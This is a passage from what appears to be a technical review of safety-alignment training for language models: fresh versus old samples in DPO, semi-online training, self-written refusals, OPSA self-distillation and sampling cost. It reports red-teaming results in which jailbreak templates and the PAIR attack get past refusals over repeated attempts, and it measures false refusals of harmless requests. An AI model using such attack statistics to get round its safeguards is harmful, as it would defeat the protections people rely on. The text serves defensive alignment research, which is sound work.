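Released models with similar averages can also differ greatly under repeated sampling. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B differed by two requests out of 313 under greedy decoding, but after 10,000 samples per request their success rates were 27% and 64%, respectively.

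Drawing modestly more samples per prompt would improve on current practice but would still miss the rarest failures. Larsen recommends ten or more samples per prompt for deployment decisions. Janiak and colleagues already drew 16 responses per prompt to measure how varied the models' answers were, and could have measured safety the same way. Sixteen samples would reveal a ρ of 5% slightly more than half the time, but would almost never reveal a ρ of 0.1%.

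## How recent and how self-generated the training responses need to be

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO matched PPO's average safety by its second round, so training responses may not have to come from the latest version of the model. In experiments on mathematics and general chat, refreshing the responses occasionally also worked about as well as refreshing them constantly. For refusals, there is better evidence about who should write the responses than about how recent they should be. Nearly all of the evidence on refusals concerns average safety or side effects rather than rare harmful completions.

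### Refreshing the samples every k steps

A developer can keep two copies of the model, one that trains and one that writes the training responses, and copy the new weights into the second after every k updates. Semi-online training is anything between fully online training (k = 1) and offline training. Iterative DPO is semi-online training with a large k, often the number of updates in a full pass through the prompts.

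The interval between collections of responses matters because training changes which failures are common. Suppose a model initially gives one kind of harmful answer, A, in 1% of its responses and another, B, in 0.01%. Training suppresses A but shifts some of its probability to B, which rises to 0.5%. A set of 10,000 responses collected before training would contain about 100 examples of A and one of B, while 10,000 fresh responses would contain about 50 of B. Collecting responses often limits how long such a shift goes uncorrected. But if B had stayed at 0.01%, the fresh set would also contain only about one example of it.

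Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze a single DPO update, assuming for simplicity that changing one response does not affect the others. The change in a response's log-probability is proportional to how often the response appears in the data times the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the policy implies. In the example, refreshing the data would therefore make the update lower B's log-probability by about 50 times as much.

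Lanchantin and colleagues compared refresh intervals using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on mathematics problems with checkable answers and, separately, on ordinary user requests scored by a reward model:

| Training | Math500 accuracy | NuminaMath accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, k = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable |
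| Semi-online DPO, k = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO, k = 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps gave the full benefit of online training. On user requests, that interval was too long, perhaps because the dataset had only 1,000 prompts and a full pass took about 32 steps. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling an online run's data lightly did no harm, but shuffling it thoroughly did.

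The tasks did not include safety, and results on one task may not carry over to another. For example, training only on user requests lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Fresh samples may explain only part of the gain, because some runs updated the reference policy along with the model that generated the responses. Each reference update lets the policy move further from where it started, as in iterative DPO.

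Two side observations from mathematics training are relevant to refusals. Adding a supervised term to protect the preferred responses did not help, because their probability did not fall much anyway. Likelihood displacement may therefore be milder when the pairs are fresh and contrast a right answer with a wrong one. The model's next-token probabilities also became much more concentrated during online and semi-online training. A policy that became similarly concentrated on refusals would be safer, but its remaining failures would take more samples to find.

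### Fresh samples and pushing down bad responses

PPO samples from the current policy and applies a "negative gradient" that lowers the probability of bad responses. Tajwar and colleagues tested methods with one, both or neither of these features on a toy problem with ten-token responses, on synthetic tasks that rewarded certain response lengths, and on general preference data. Each feature helped by itself, and the two together usually helped more. When the reward favored very short responses, DPO on fresh pairs learned faster and reached a better result than both offline DPO and PPO.

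Fresh samples helped most when the reference policy rarely wrote the best responses. When the reward favored responses of typical length, older samples did about as well. A model that already refuses most harmful requests is closer to the second case, so fresh samples may add little to its average safety. A model that usually complies has more to gain from them, if it refuses often enough for training to reinforce the refusals.

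Some reuse of old samples was also harmless in the task that rewarded short responses, where PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's safeguards against samples that no longer match the policy.

They explain the benefit of both ingredients through mode-seeking, which depends on how training measures the distance to the optimal policy π*. Supervised training on good responses minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), an average over π*'s responses. This penalizes π for giving low probability to any response that is likely under π*, so π spreads its probability over all the good responses, which is called mode-covering. On-policy reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), an average over π's own responses. This penalizes π for producing responses that are unlikely under π*, and it is mode-seeking because π can improve quickly by concentrating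 on a few of the best responses. DPO behaves similarly because the probability it takes from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses that are already likely.

One good refusal is enough for a harmful request, so mode-seeking seems well suited to refusals. But it does not prevent learning from slowing as harm becomes rare. If every response has its own logit, one gradient step of size η changes the logit of response y by the following amounts, leaving out a constant shared by all responses:

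mode-covering: η · ( π*(y) − π(y) )

mode-seeking: η · π(y) · ( log( π*(y) / π(y) ) + KL(π ‖ π*) )

Suppose a prompt has one refusal and one harmful answer, and the harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the policy and one in ten billion under the optimum. The mode-seeking step then lowers the log-odds of harm about 14 times as much as the mode-covering step. Both steps still shrink roughly in proportion to the harmful answer's probability under the policy. The experiments measured reward on tasks unrelated to safety, so they did not test the effect on refusals.

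### When a model's own responses are the worse choice

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that DPO sometimes works better with other models' responses. They trained three models for two rounds each. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many models, or from the model itself. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality:

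| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own pairs | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback pairs twice | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback pairs, then own pairs | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from pairs of its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own pairs. After a round on UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr gained about four times as much from its own pairs as from more UltraFeedback data.

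Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later benefits more from high-quality responses, which by then it can write itself. The results for Llama 3 and Zephyr fit this proposal well. The evidence from Phi-2 is weaker because its scores differ by only about two points, some of which may be due to chance. The three models also differ in size and earlier training, either of which could affect how useful their own responses are.

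If refusals work the same way, a model that seldom refuses should start with outside examples and move to its own samples later. Xu and colleagues followed this order, starting iterative DPO after supervised training on safe responses. Outside examples could become useful again near the end of training, when the model's own samples contain almost no harmful answers. Sun and colleagues did not test safety, so both suggestions are extrapolations.

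### Who should write the refusals

A developer can sample responses from the model only once, before training. These responses are self-generated but not recent, and some of the best evidence on refusals comes from training on them.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. For the preferred responses in its safety DPO pairs, they considered using either human-written refusals from an existing collection or refusals that the model itself wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. In both cases, the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's ordinary one. They chose the model's own refusals because the human-written ones made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities.

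They attribute these side effects to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model gave each token a typical probability of one in 50. Suppose a 25-token refusal has a perplexity of 50 in a human's wording and 3 in the model's own. Its probability is then about 10⁻⁴² in the human's wording and 10⁻¹² in the model's. With β at 0.1, the DPO gradient has mostly faded once the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about half a billion. Even if that whole gain went to the refusal, the human's wording would reach a probability of only about 10⁻³⁴, while the model's own would reach roughly one in 2,000. The model would practically never write the human's refusal, so any improvement would have to come from a broader shift toward refusing, which could spread to harmless requests.

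The wording may also matter because a model that learns a generic apology is less likely to limit it to harmful requests. In the report's example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal is a short apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal explains the harm and suggests ways to protect a computer. Li and colleagues report no refusal rates, so the size of the side effects is unknown, and their choice does not show which refusals leave fewer rare harmful responses.

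Wang and colleagues measured how a similar choice affected average safety. In one version of their DPO data, the preferred response came from the original safety dataset and the rejected response came from the model being trained. After training on this data, six models gave harmful answers to between 31% and 69% of 100 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o. When both responses came from the model being trained, the range was 1% to 29%. All six models also did better with the self-generated pairs when judged by a simple keyword check.

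When both responses came from the original dataset, attack success rates were between 4% and 41%, well below those for the mixed pairs on every model. Mixing two writers within a pair therefore seems to do more damage than using outside text. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which fits the idea that the model had learned to tell the writers apart. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the obvious clues from one set of mixed pairs, which had an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the lengths, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting and 53% after they matched how relevant the responses were.

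Ordinary capability tests might not reveal this problem. When Wang and colleagues built general preference pairs in the same ways, the average scores on five benchmarks hardly differed.

The two responses in a self-generated pair still need to differ in a useful way. Training on Razin and colleagues' self-generated data reduced refusals because most pairs contained two refusals. The Bilibili method has the same weakness when the model's ordinary response is already a refusal, so it works best on requests the model still answers.

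### On-policy self-distillation

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines self-generated refusals with fresh sampling. Its method, OPSA, uses two copies of one model, a student and a frozen teacher. Both receive the same prompt, but the teacher also receives an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful, or an instruction to help if it is harmless. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at every token of that response. The student never receives the instructions, so it has to learn the behavior without them.

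The teacher's instruction needs to be effective at making responses safe. Fu and colleagues tried three instructions on three models and found that they turned unsafe responses into safe ones for 9% to 78% of harmful requests, depending on the instruction and model. For each model, the more effective the instruction was, the safer the trained student was.

The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, an offline method in which the model writes refusals once, a safety classifier removes the failures, and supervised training follows. Each cell gives the result for ThinkSafe and then for OPSA:

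| Model | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.0% / 15.4% | 14.8% / 6.4% | 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.8% / 3.9% | 4.6% / 11.9% | 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1% / 1.9% | 8.1% / 6.2% | 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0% / 32.3% | 13.9% / 6.3% | 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 10.0% / 8.8% | 8.0% / 4.1% | 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA gave fewer harmful responses on four of the five models, fewer false refusals on four, and a higher average score across mathematics, science and coding tests on all five. Fu and colleagues attribute these results to on-policy training, but OPSA also replaces a supervised loss on one written response with a comparison of probabilities at every token. Separating the two effects would require testing the same token-level loss on fixed responses.

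They also trained on a larger model's responses, which left harmful response rates at 34% to 51%. Those models refused fewer than 3% of harmless requests, so training on outside responses may simply have produced fewer refusals overall.

The direction of the KL divergence also affected the balance between harmful responses and false refusals. On Qwen3 0.6B, the mode-covering direction gave 11.8% harmful responses and 10.3% false refusals, while the mode-seeking direction gave 13.6% and 8.5%. The main experiments used an equal mixture of the two, which gave more harmful responses (15.4%) but fewer false refusals (6.4%) than either direction alone.

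OPSA's loss could help with rare failures because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a harmful opening that it has not sampled. With OPSA, an opening token with a probability of one in 10,000 contributes to every update, even when the student samples a refusal. The contribution is small because it is roughly proportional to that probability. However, if the teacher still has a ρ of 0.1% on a prompt despite its instruction, a student that copied it perfectly would have the same ρ.

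Fu and colleagues come closer than most to testing repeated attempts. They placed each of 159 harmful requests in 113 human-written jailbreak templates and sampled three responses to each version, for 339 attempts per request. On Qwen3 8B, the average attack success rate was only 1.4% with ThinkSafe and 0.7% with OPSA, but at least one attempt succeeded for 90.6% and 61.6% of requests, respectively. On R1-Distill 1.5B, OPSA had a higher average attack success rate than ThinkSafe (31.5% versus 26.1%), but a smaller share of requests with at least one successful attempt (96.9% versus 100%).

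These tests mostly vary the wording, so they do not estimate ρ for any single prompt. Sampling at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 would also hide many rare openings. Judge errors matter at this scale too. A false-alarm rate of 0.1%, independent across attempts, would by itself make 29% of requests appear to fail at least once in 339 attempts. On three of the five models, OPSA was less robust than ThinkSafe to PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts based on the model's responses.

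### The cost of sampling and labelling

Fresher data usually costs more to produce, though the methods differ in what they have to generate and grade:

| Training data | Responses to generate | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Existing preference pairs | None | Already done |
| The model's own pairs, collected once | Several per prompt | Once, usually by a reward model |
| Semi-online or online DPO | Several per prompt, throughout training | Throughout training, by a reward model or a rule |
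| GRPO | A group per prompt, throughout training | Throughout training, by a reward model or a rule |
| OPSA | Throughout training | None, but the teacher must process every response |

HyPO also avoids some of the work, since it generates new responses without grading them. OPSA needs each prompt labeled harmful or harmless, but it doesn't need labels for the responses.

A semi-online run generates as many responses as an online run of the same length, but Lanchantin and colleagues explain that it saves time because the model can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel, without waiting for each update. The time saved grows with k and is larger for big models, which generate text slowly. DPO also needs less memory per update than GRPO because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of a whole group, though it may still have to generate a larger pool to choose those two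 from.

More sampling can also be worth the time it takes. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO on fresh pairs compared well in running time with on-policy reinforcement learning and even with offline methods, which sometimes never reached as good a policy.

When harmful responses are rare, finding them takes the most effort. If ρ is one in 10,000, a developer needs about 10,000 samples to get one harmful response, and people may then have to pick it out from dozens of false alarms. Offline training can reuse that example for many updates, while strictly on-policy training discards it after one.

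Harmful answers from other models are much easier to collect, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that pairing them with the model's own refusals could teach the model to recognize who wrote a response instead of whether it is harmful. A developer could instead reverse the Bilibili method by using a system prompt to make the model write the harmful answer itself. The model would then have written both responses, although the instructed answers might differ from the harmful answers it occasionally gives without instruction.
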